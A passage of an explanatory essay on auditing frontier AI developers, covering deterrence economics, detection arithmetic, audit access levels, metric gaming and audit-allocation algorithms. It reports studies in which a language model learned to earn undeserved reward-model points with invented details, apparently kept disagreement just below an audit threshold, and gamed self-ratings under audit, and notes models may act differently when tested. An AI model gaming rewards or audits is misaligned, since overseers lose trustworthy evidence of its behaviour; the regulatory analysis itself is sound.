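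They suggest that small penalties can weaken managers' own wish to obey the law, or that plants become less careful after a rival is fined because they think the risk of a fine has passed. If something similar happens in AI, a few token fines could do more harm than good. But the finding depends too much on the choice of measure to base a policy on it.

Other studies of companies don't settle the matter. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Friesen and Earnhart put hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the same Act. The managers were equally sensitive to the size and the likelihood of a fine, as Becker's model predicts for risk-neutral people, though they may act differently in practice. Shimshack and Ward (2008) cite a study by Stafford in which hazardous-waste violations fell after the maximum penalty rose, so severity can deter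 too.

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues ran the largest experiment, reported in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023). They worked with a tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay, and varied the information in them about audit probabilities and penalty rates. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way the expected penalty would predict, which casts doubt on whether firms calculate it. The 2017 version proposes that the letters frightened firms into neglecting the probabilities, so that audits work like scarecrows. If so, a regulator could audit fairly rarely, as Becker wanted, provided that everyone hears about the audits, though a frontier developer with a large legal department may be harder to scare than a small firm.

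Earnhart and Friesen's working paper reports that studies of ordinary crime tend to find certainty of punishment a more effective deterrent than severity, while laboratory experiments find the opposite. For companies, the evidence supports combining a real chance of detection with a substantial fine, but it does not show that either is reliably more effective than the other.

### An experiment with language models

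In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues tested Becker's prediction by auditing language models during training. Developers often train a model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. The reward model scores imperfectly, so the first model learns to earn points that its answers don't deserve, for instance by stating invented details confidently. The paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, calls these undeserved points rent, the economists' word for income that a firm gets by exploiting the rules rather than by producing anything.

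The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and a reward model built from the same base. An audit replaced the usual score with the average from two stronger reward models and subtracted a fine in proportion to the rent, above a small tolerance. The audit probabilities were 2%, 5% and 20%, with fine rates of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so that probability times fine rate was always 1. Each setting had three training runs of 600 steps.

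Two other language models then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after this training. If only the expected fine mattered, all three settings should have done equally well.

| Audit probability | Fine rate | Win rate against the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with severe penalties barely improved on no audits. But almost all of the gain came between 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits while adding only another half a point. Becker's case for rare audits also rests on their being cheaper, and the experiment doesn't measure what half a point is worth.

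Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to the variance of the training signal. After each batch of answers, training adjusts the model according to how much better or worse each answer scored than others to the same prompt. The lowest relative score was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. A few heavily penalized answers therefore dominated each adjustment, and the model learned little from the rest.

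More frequent audits also give the model more scores from the better judges, which could raise quality even without deterrence. The researchers tested this by running 5% audits with no fine. The win rate rose to 68.0%, about a third of the gain from 5% audits with fines, which suggests that the fines caused most of that gain. They ran this test only at 5%, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between 2% and 20% audits comes from the better scores.

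They also tried auditing the answers on which two reward models disagreed most. Per audit, this worked about as well as auditing answers at random. They saw slight signs that the model learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit, but the difference from random audits could have been due to chance.

The result applies to companies only as an analogy, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators. Their model was not given the audit probability or the size of the fine. Fines affected its behavior only through training, after they had been imposed, which is why rare, enormous fines trained it so poorly. A developer can read the maximum fine in the statute, estimate its chance of being fined, and decide to comply before that happens. The analogy is closest where a developer has to learn the odds from experience. If the detection probability were 1%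 and all ten developers broke a rule every year, they would see about one fine a decade, which would give them little evidence about the odds.

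## What an audit can find and what it costs

The examples so far have taken the detection probability as given. In practice, it depends on the audits a regulator pays for, and a team with a few weeks and limited access can check only part of what a developer does.

Suppose a developer has n safety controls, meaning procedures that keep a risk down, such as a rule that two people must approve every release. Auditors pick m of them at random, and each check finds a defect that is there with probability q. The detection rate for any one defect is then

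d = q × m/n.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) works through a case in which an audit checks 8 of 20 controls and catches a defect in a checked control with probability q = 0.8. One audit therefore catches a given defect with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. If the developer never fixes the defect, three yearly audits catch it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.686. If the probability of an audit each year is 20% instead of 100%, the detection probability is 6.4% a year and about 18% over three years.

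The three-year figure also assumes that the auditors draw a fresh sample each time. If they return to the same eight controls every year, their chance of catching the defect never rises above 40%, because they never look at the other twelve. If they start each year with the controls they haven't yet checked, their chance reaches 83% in three years. But a developer that works out the pattern will know which controls it can neglect each year.

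Darapaneni and colleagues recommend raising q with automated checks instead of hiring more auditors. In their example, perfect checks would raise the detection rate only from 32% to 40%, while checking all twenty controls would raise it to 80%. Automation would help more by making it cheap to check every control.

Widespread neglect is much easier to find than a single lapse. If five of the twenty controls are defective, the same eight checks find at least one defect 88% of the time.

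### Sampling records and testing models

Auditors also sample records, such as test logs and incident reports. If a share r of the records reveals a violation, auditors who read k records at random will find at least one such record with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. When r is 1%, reading 299 records gives them a 95% chance of finding one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the general formula for the sample size, which for 95% confidence is k ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − r), or roughly 3/r.

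Auditors need to read far more records to find rarer violations. If 0.1% of records contain a violation, they need to read 2,995 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading 299, which is enough when the rate is 1%, would give them only a 26% chance. At ten minutes per record, 299 records take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500, or three months of one auditor's time.

Small archives need smaller samples because each clean record an auditor checks leaves fewer that could be bad. With five bad records among 500, a sample of 225 is enough. Statisticians call this discovery sampling. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from the American government laboratory PNNL, describes the version for a limited number of items.

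If violations affected 1% of records or more, auditors would probably see at least one in a sample of 299, provided the developer didn't choose the records. A clean sample still doesn't prove that there were no violations.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a model with a list of dangerous requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 requests that produces no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely from a model that answers 0.5% of such requests harmfully as from one that answers 1% harmfully. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

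Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than long lists. In Kaur's illustration, a team gets a harmful answer from a dangerous model nine times out of ten and from a safe model one time out of ten. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list at the 0.1% rate. The attempt is informative because of the gap between the two success rates, so a team that breaks safe and dangerous models equally often provides no evidence about which kind it is testing.

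*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% means little unless the developer also gives the number of trials and explains how it chose them. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### When a finding is wrong

Suppose that 5% of developers violate a rule, and that audits catch 80% of the violators but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In 1,000 audits, the auditors examine 50 violators and catch 40. They also flag about 48 of the 950 compliant developers. Only about 46% of the developers they flag are violators.

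In general, if v is the share of developers in violation and f is the rate of false findings among compliant ones, the share of findings that are correct is

vd / (vd + (1 − v)f).

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If 20% of developers broke the rule, 80% of those flagged by the same audit would be actual violators. Each finding therefore becomes less reliable as compliance improves, including when the regulator's earlier fines caused the improvement.

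A finding raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 46%, which justifies a closer look but hardly a fine of several hundred million euros. If a second, independent team audits the 88 flagged developers with the same accuracy, about 93% of those it flags again are violators. This adds only 9% to the number of audits, but it wrongly clears eight of the 40 violators the first audit caught, so the overall detection rate falls from 80% to 64%. The second audit helps less if both teams are likely to make the same mistake, such as misreading the same vague rule.

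False findings also weaken deterrence, because a developer that complies may be fined anyway. Deterrence depends on how much a violation adds to the expected penalty, so the condition becomes a(d − f)F ≥ G. For an outcome rule with a detection rate (d) of 30% and a false-finding rate (f) of 20%, false findings remove two-thirds of the deterrent effect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting an auditor's false-flag rate, where measured, beside its detection rate.

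### What each kind of access can show

Documents are the easiest evidence for an auditor to request, and they may be enough to check a process rule. But an auditor who has only documents has to take most of their contents on trust.

Making the auditor more independent doesn't solve this. *Who Audits Whom* includes a model of audits with four kinds of fault. In it, an auditor who is appointed by the regulator but sees only the provider's logs finds and reports all faults of one kind, 86% of another and none of the other two. These numbers come from the paper's assumptions, not from real audits, but an auditor who sees only the logs can't find a fault that left no trace in them.

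With query access, auditors can prompt the model themselves and see whether it will write working code for a cyberattack. They learn more if they can also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because this shows what the model could do if the filters failed. They still learn nothing about models the developer hasn't disclosed. They may also miss poor security, since a developer can guard its public interface well and leave the servers that store its model weights exposed.

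With training records and model weights, auditors can rerun the developer's evaluations, check whether it reported only the favorable ones, and confirm that the model they tested is the one being sold. Records of computing use can also reveal a training run that the developer did not disclose, although proving that no such run took place may require counting chips.

Interviews and site visits show whether staff follow written policies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose using interviews to check whether staff understand their own work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so people may be approving work they haven't understood. Auditors would choose a piece of research and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The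 staff would have to explain how the work functions and why they did it that way, without AI supplying the answers. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they could.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance, so auditors would have to look for warning signs as well as sample at random.

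Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
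| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
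| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They thought that, with investment in the methods, AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to embedding outside auditors with meaningful internal access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites Anthropic's September announcement of a partnership with the consultancy Accenture for this purpose.

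The boundary between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for deterrence. In audits at the two lower levels, auditors can catch carelessness, but they largely assume the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. They are likely to miss a developer that skips a test and then forges the report, so the probability of detecting such a violation may be close to zero even if they come every year.

### What audits cost

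Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty". By those estimates, a yearly audit of ten developers would cost $3 million to $6 million at AAL-1 and at least $10 million at AAL-2.

Running standard tests accounts for very little of an audit's cost. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a test of hacking skills, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at April 2025 prices and less than $2 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The estimates for the hardest part of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, are $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1. Checking the tests for errors is cheap too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI system did this for about 60 cents per task, so checking a test with 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400.

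More realistic testing costs more. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that judging whether automated audits resembled real use cost about as much as producing the audits, and that a single comparison cost $12,800. That is still much less than the $300,000 cost of the cheapest full audit. A regulator short of money mainly lacks skilled people to decide what to test, get access and interpret the results.

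Audits also burden developers. Their engineers have to answer the auditors' questions, and every outsider with access to the weights is another person who might leak or lose them. Developers can reduce that risk by having auditors work on site or on monitored devices, but this slows the audit.

If 5% of developers violate a rule and audits catch 80% of them, it takes 25 audits on average to find one violator. At $1 million per audit, that is $25 million per violator found, not counting the cost of sorting out false findings. Cost per violator found can be a misleading measure, because a programme that deterred every violation would find no violators and still be worth paying for.

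### Passing an audit without reducing the harm

Audits often produce a score, and a company can improve its score without reducing harm. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this problem for online platforms that recommend content to children. In their example, a detector scores each item from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the items it recommends average at most 0.20.

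The platform can present the same harmful item in different ways, such as with a new caption. One item in the example scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in an altered form that does just as much harm. The altered form is also the platform's most profitable option, so the platform recommends nothing else. All of its recommendations are then harmful, but its average score is 0.15, which passes comfortably.

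To fix this, Burnat and Davidson group the versions that mean the same thing and give each one the highest score in its group. The altered item now scores 0.95, and the most profitable way to pass the audit is to show only 7.4% harmful content. The new scores also limit the share of harmful content, whatever the platform does. Every harmful group in the example scores at least 0.85, so a platform with an average score of 0.20 can't be showing more than 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, harmful content.

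The example is synthetic, and the guarantee covers only the versions that the auditor has listed and grouped correctly, so a platform that invents a new kind of disguise escapes it. The remedy is still easy to apply to frontier models. A developer could train its model to refuse the exact questions in a published safety test, so an auditor should ask each question in many wordings and score the model on its worst answer.

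Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study what a regulator can enforce with query access alone. They look for a scheme that keeps every non-compliant provider out of the market without driving out any compliant one. They prove that one exists only if every mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (The full condition is that the results which fail the rule form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set.)

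Suppose a rule requires a medical model to answer at least 60% of questions correctly in English and at least 60% in Spanish. Model A gets 90% right in English and 50% in Spanish, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability gets 70% in both languages and passes, without improving either model. A regulator who wanted to ban both models would not have intended this, though it is arguably fine because Spanish speakers do get correct answers 70% of the time.

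A provider can often pass a checklist by combining models that fail on different items. The regulator can fail such mixtures too, but it will then reject some compliant providers whose results look the same. Or it can replace the separate minimums with a weighted average, which no mixture of failing models can pass. This makes the rule enforceable but weakens its protections. For example, Spanish speakers would be less protected because a provider could make up for poor Spanish with excellent English.

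Where the condition holds, the regulator can shift the burden of proof to providers. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on its model's test results. The regulator offers only licences on which a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee. Singh and colleagues tried this with two classifiers that identify birds in pictures, one of which relied too much on the background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, the better classifier reached the maximum and the other did not recover its fee.

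The scheme depends on providers knowing how well their models will do and staying away if they expect to lose money. It also covers only what shows up in a model's answers, so a regulator cannot use queries to find out whether a company reported a security breach.

### What automation could change

AI may make both compliance and auditing cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will be able to run safety evaluations, search models for weaknesses, monitor incidents and draft reports to regulators. They would save less where a rule requires human testers, physical security or a fixed waiting period, which better software can't shorten.

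Cheaper compliance also makes violations less tempting. If automation cut the gain from skipping a test from 50 million to 5 million, a fine of 600 million would deter the violation at a detection probability of about 0.8% instead of 8.3%. For a regulator with few auditors, cutting that gain could help more than any improvement in the audits.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also suggests that some laws should take effect only once a tool can automate compliance with them. In its sample clause, the tool must determine whether a model is dangerous enough to fall under the law, for no more than $10,000 per model and with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. If only one model in a hundred is that dangerous, half the models flagged by a tool that just meets this standard will be false alarms. The clause does require a summary that people can review. A bigger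 risk is that the dangerous models may arrive before the tool does, so the law would not be in effect when it is most needed.

Better detection tools could also reduce the number of audits. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether companies have removed people's data from their trained models. When violations are very hard to detect, the auditor does best not to inspect. As detection becomes easier, the auditor inspects more, but beyond a certain point it inspects less to save money. The overall chance of detecting a violation still rises, because each inspection is so much more likely to find one.

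AI auditors may share the blind spots of the systems they examine. In the model from *Who Audits Whom*, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the company it audits finds and reports only 9% of the faults in three of the four categories. A regulator would do better to use a different developer's model, but there are few frontier developers, and the supplier may be the audited company's rival.

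People would still have to decide whether a developer's cybersecurity is "adequate", whether a test covers the dangers that matter, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare, but require them to conduct the interview and justify the grade from their own understanding. An official who proposes a large European fine needs that kind of understanding to defend it at the hearing and in court.

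## How to allocate a limited number of audits

A regulator with few auditors has to decide which developers to audit. Suppose developers A, B, C and D would gain 30, 60, 120 and 240 million a year, respectively, by breaking a rule. The fine is 600 million and, for simplicity, an audit always finds a violation, so the detection probability equals the audit rate. Dividing each gain by the fine gives the audit rate needed to deter each developer: 5% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 40% for D.

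Deterring all four takes 0.75 audits a year on average. Suppose the regulator can afford only 0.35, or about one audit every three years. If it spreads them evenly, each developer faces an audit rate of 8.75%, which deters only A. If it gives A, B and C exactly the rates they need and ignores D, it deters three developers for the same money. It could do this with a yearly lottery that picks A with a probability of 5%, B with 10%, C with 20% and nobody with 65%. (It would have to keep running the lottery even though, if the lottery works, the audits find nothing.)

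The even split fails because B, C and D each get some audits but too few to change their decisions. In this simple model, a developer that needs an audit rate of 40% to be deterred but faces 39% behaves as if nobody audited it. Real regulators don't know the gains this precisely. If D's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 280 million, a rate of 40% has an even chance of deterring it, and the regulator needs 47% to be sure.

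Counting deterred developers also doesn't account for how much harm each would do. The table adds invented figures for harm. The loss to society is the harm minus the developer's gain.

| Developer | Gain | Harm | Loss to society | Audit rate that deters | Loss prevented per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 million | 80 million | 50 million | 5% | 1,000 million |
| B | 60 million | 160 million | 100 million | 10% | 1,000 million |
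| C | 120 million | 220 million | 100 million | 20% | 500 million |
| D | 240 million | 1,240 million | 1,000 million | 40% | 2,500 million |

D is now by far the best use of an audit, but 0.35 audits a year can't deter it. The regulator should still audit A, B and C, which prevents a loss of 250 million. With 0.40 audits a year, it should audit only D, which prevents a loss of 1,000 million. One more audit every twenty years therefore prevents an additional loss of 750 million a year. If the regulator can't add that audit, it could deter D by raising the fine to 686 million, which is enough at an audit rate of 35%.

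With 0.40 audits, A, B and C break the rule every year, and the regulator is right to let them. Tolerating a violation can also be best when the regulator could afford to stop it. At 2 million per audit, deterring C costs 0.4 million a year, which is worth paying to prevent a loss of 100 million. But if C's violation did only 120.3 million of harm, the net loss to society would be 0.3 million, less than the cost of the audits.

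### Auditing what developers report

A regulator can also ask developers for information first and choose its audits based on their answers. Economists call the basic model *costly state verification*, after a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. An investor pays for a project, but only the project's owner sees how much it earns. The owner would like to report low earnings and pay the investor less, and the investor can learn the truth only by paying for an audit. When audits can't be random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits if and only if the owner reports earnings too low to pay it.

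Something similar applies to AI if the law requires safeguards costing, say, 60 million for models that turn out to be dangerous. A developer might falsely report that its model is safe, but it has no reason to falsely report that its model is dangerous, so only the "safe" reports need auditing. If eight of ten developers report that their models are safe and each audit costs 2 million, auditing all eight costs 16 million.

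In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png argued for auditing such reports at random. The threat of an audit is enough to keep people honest, so the investor needn't audit every report. With a fine of 600 million, auditing 10% of the "safe" reports removes the gain from lying, and the expected cost falls from 16 million to 1.6 million. Mookherjee and Png also found that people should be rewarded when an audit proves them honest. For a developer, the reward might be a partial refund of its licence fee.

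These models let the regulator buy as many audits as the reports warrant, but a regulator with a fixed staff can't do that. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance each year of filing a report that deserves an audit. With ten developers, an average of two such reports arrive each year, but some years there are four and other years none. If the staff can do only two audits a year, the regulator fails to audit 24% of the reports it should, on average. With 1,000 developers and 200 audits, the number of such reports varies much less relative to its average, and the regulator misses only about 2.5%.

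Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, prove more generally that a fixed audit capacity becomes as good as a flexible budget as the number of firms and the number of audits grow together. Frontier AI has so few developers that the difference between the two matters. The AI Office can reduce this difference by hiring outside experts when it needs them, which the AI Act allows.

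Brzustowski and Erlanson also work out the best way to use a fixed number of audits when the regulator hands out something that every firm wants more of, such as carbon permits. Each firm says how many permits it needs. A firm that asks for less than a cutoff gets a basic number without an audit. A firm that asks for more may face an audit. It gets its full request if the audit confirms it, nothing if the audit shows it lied, and less than it asked for if it isn't audited.

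In one of their cases, there are two firms and one audit. If each firm's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 permits, the cutoff is about 16. A firm that asks for 30 permits has a 30% chance of being audited and gets 23 if it isn't. A firm that asks for 80 has a 77% chance of being audited and gets 69 if it isn't. A firm that lies therefore gets about 16 permits on average, whichever number it asks for (70% of 23, or 23% of 69). If one lie got a firm fewer permits on average than the others, the regulator would be using more audits on that lie than necessary.

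The scheme could be adapted to the number of users a developer may serve in a limited trial. A small trial would need no audit, and the chance of an audit would rise with the number of users requested. But because the regulator is short of auditors, honest developers that were not audited would have to serve fewer users than they should. A fine avoids this problem when audits are accurate, since only violators pay it.

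### Algorithms for setting audit rates

With four developers, a regulator can find the best allocation by hand. Computer scientists have studied larger problems, such as which of a hospital's patient records to check for snooping by staff. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses this as its main example. The hospital can audit one record, and an employee chooses one to snoop on. The hospital first announces the probability of auditing each record and the size of the punishment. The employee knows both and picks the record that benefits them most. Harsh punishment also hurts the hospital, because it makes the hospital an unpleasant place to work.

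The algorithm's inputs are the value of each record to the employee, with and without an audit, the hospital's loss from each violation, and the cost of punishment. For each record, the algorithm finds the best policy on the assumption that the employee will choose that record. It then keeps the best of these policies. Standard methods don't work for this calculation because the audit probability is multiplied by the punishment.

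Blocki and colleagues simplified this problem by showing that, apart from two special cases they solve separately, the hospital should either never audit a record or audit it just often enough to make it only as tempting as the one the employee picks. A computer can then get as close to the best policy as the hospital likes. The time each case takes grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of records.

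An auditor can use the same reasoning to choose what to check within one developer. Suppose the developer can skip one of three tests, which would gain it 20, 40 or 80 million, and the auditor has time to check one of them. If the auditor finds the skipped test, the developer loses the gain and pays a fine of 60 million. The auditor should check the tests with probabilities of 15.7%, 32.5% and 51.8%, in that order. The developer then expects to gain about 7.5 million whichever test it skips, so it still skips one. Raising the fine to 85 million lets the auditor deter the developer from skipping any of them.

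*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes how likely each claim should be to be audited in a large population where everyone makes a claim, such as benefit applicants stating their savings. Its inputs are the possible claims, the payment for each claim and the penalty if it is false, the share of people who truly belong in each category, the cost of an audit, and the value to the regulator of every combination of truth and claim.

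In their simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. A false claim gains 1, so the deterrence condition gives an audit rate of 1/4. Below that rate everyone entitled to 1 lies, and above it nobody does. At exactly 1/4 they gain the same either way, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the regulator. The regulator should therefore audit at a rate just above 1/4, but no rate is best, because it could always save a little by going closer to 1/4. This is why the algorithm is guaranteed only to come within a chosen margin of the best result. For the same reason, a careful regulator would audit A, B and C in the opening example slightly more often than 5%, 10% and 20% of the time.

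When there are more categories, people entitled to less than some threshold lie, and everyone else is honest. Das and colleagues show that the auditor can steer all the liars towards the same false claim, so the algorithm has few policies to compare, only 100 when there are ten categories.

The regulator can set the algorithm to maximise either its own payoff or the welfare of everyone, including the applicants. In the simulations, the policy that maximises everyone's welfare uses fewer audits and allows more lies, because a payment on a false claim is a loss to the regulator but mostly a transfer for society. In one case where most applicants were entitled to the highest payment, the best policy was to let everyone claim it and save the cost of the audits.

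A small fixed audit budget can be useless in this model. In the simplest example, with 100 applicants, a budget of 25 audits or fewer may leave everyone claiming the higher payment, because the audits are spread over too many claims to deter anyone.

Neither algorithm is much help with a handful of AI developers. *Audit Games* models one violator who commits one violation, whereas several developers may break the rules in the same year. Das and colleagues assume that audits never make mistakes and that the population is so large that no individual affects the overall pattern of claims. They leave small groups and unreliable audits to future work. They also offer a version that learns the mix of applicants over time, but halving its average shortfall takes up to four times as many rounds, which could mean decades if each round is a year. Both algorithms also need the regulator to supply the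 gains and harms, and with ten developers, estimating those figures is harder than doing the calculation.

### Why some audits should be random

Using reports to decide whom to audit goes wrong when a developer can avoid an audit by leaving something out. Both American laws and the AI Act require developers to report serious incidents, and an overworked regulator might audit the developers that report them. Suppose an audit costs a developer 5 million in staff time and delays, the fine for hiding an incident is 100 million, and an audit of a developer that hid one uncovers it half the time. If the regulator audits only developers that report incidents, a developer that hides one avoids both the audit and the fine, saving 5 million.

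To fix this, the regulator can also audit silent developers at random. At an audit rate of a, silence costs a developer a × (5 + 0.5 × 100) million on average, which reaches 5 million when a is about 9%. At that rate, reporting is at least as cheap as silence, even though every developer that reports still gets an audit.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a question, then rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. To check a rating, they changed that part three times and measured how often the answer changed. The model lost points according to the squared difference between its rating and that frequency. Checking every part would have taken a lot of computation, so they compared rules for choosing which parts to check.

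Even an honest rating loses points, because three trials give only a rough measurement. If changing a part alters the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average when an auditor checks it. If auditors check highly rated parts more often, the model can avoid this loss by rating the part zero.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always chose the ratings with the best expected score. When audits followed the ratings, it reported only 63% of the parts truthfully and rated the rest at zero. When audits ignored the ratings, it was always truthful. Setting aside 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the ratings brought truthful reporting back to about 98%, without increasing the number of audits. Giving the agent a bonus for each part it reported didn't work, because the agent then exaggerated the influence of parts that had none.

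Five commercial models optimized less consistently than the simulated agent. They nearly always chose the ratings with the highest expected scores when the researchers showed them a table of those scores, but they adapted much less to the audit rule when the researchers only described it. A frontier developer will probably behave more like the simulated agent, because its lawyers can draw up such a table.

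Regulators shouldn't copy the figure of 10%, though, because it is a share of the audit budget, and the deterrence condition depends on the audit rate. If a regulator does two audits a year and assigns 10% of them at random, it has 0.2 random audits a year, so each of ten developers has a 2% chance of getting one. At that rate, the fine for hiding an incident would have to be 490 million instead of 100 million. The proof shows only that honesty is better for a developer than rating everything at zero. The evidence that it is also better than subtler omissions comes from the simulations.

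### Auditing past violators more often

A regulator can also decide whom to audit based on their compliance records. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why American firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though inspections were rare and regulators seldom fined the violators they caught. By Becker's reasoning, most of these firms would have broken the rules.

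*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) explains Harrington's answer. The regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often. If it catches a firm in the ordinary group breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the strict group, which the firm can leave only by passing an inspection. A firm in the strict group therefore has reason to comply both to avoid a fine and to return to the ordinary group.

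Let a₁ and a₂ be the audit rates in the ordinary and strict groups, and u the probability that a firm in the strict group returns to the ordinary one after passing an audit. Let δ be the value to the firm of a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If only the strict group faces a fine, F, a firm complies there as long as its gain from violation satisfies

G ≤ a₂F × [1 + δa₂u / (1 − δ(1 − a₁))].

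The part before the brackets is the ordinary expected penalty, and the part in brackets adds the value of leaving the strict group. For example, take a fine of 100 million, audit rates of 10% and 50%, a u of 20% and a δ of 0.95. The expected penalty in the strict group is 50 million a year, but a firm there will comply even if it could gain up to 83 million by violating.

Now suppose the gain is 80 million. A regulator that treats every year alike has to audit the firm 80% of the time to make it comply. Under Harrington's scheme, the firm spends about half its time in each group and faces an average audit rate of only 30%. But it complies only in the strict group and breaks the rule whenever it is in the ordinary one.

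Friesen found a version that needs fewer audits. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the ordinary group. A firm still has to pass an inspection to leave the strict group. With the same gain and fine, this keeps the firm compliant half the time with an average audit rate of about 21%. It works only when the gain isn't too large relative to the fine and the regulator isn't aiming for very high compliance.

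Friesen also shows that neither version helps if the goal is full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters Harrington's strict group, so the threat of that group can't influence it, and the regulator must audit the ordinary group at the same rate as it would without groups. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for the most serious AI safety rules, where letting each developer skip dangerous-capability tests every other year would defeat the purpose. It is better suited to minor duties such as filing summaries on time.

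Harrington's result doesn't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attributed to the limits of people's reasoning.

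*Regulatory Dealing* offers a different solution to the puzzle, in which the regulator overlooks some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a developer gains 15 million by filing a report late and 18 million by skipping a test, and the expected penalty is 10 million for each. If the regulator pursues both violations, the developer commits both and makes a net gain of 13 million. If the regulator forgives late reports from developers that run the test, the developer runs the test, files late and keeps 15 million. The regulator gets the more important kind of compliance by tolerating late reports, even though this makes it look lax to outsiders.

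### What inspectors know

All these schemes give the regulator a fixed rule for choosing audits. Inspectors could instead use their own judgement, which may be better informed than any rule but is open to favouritism. The best evidence on this is an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

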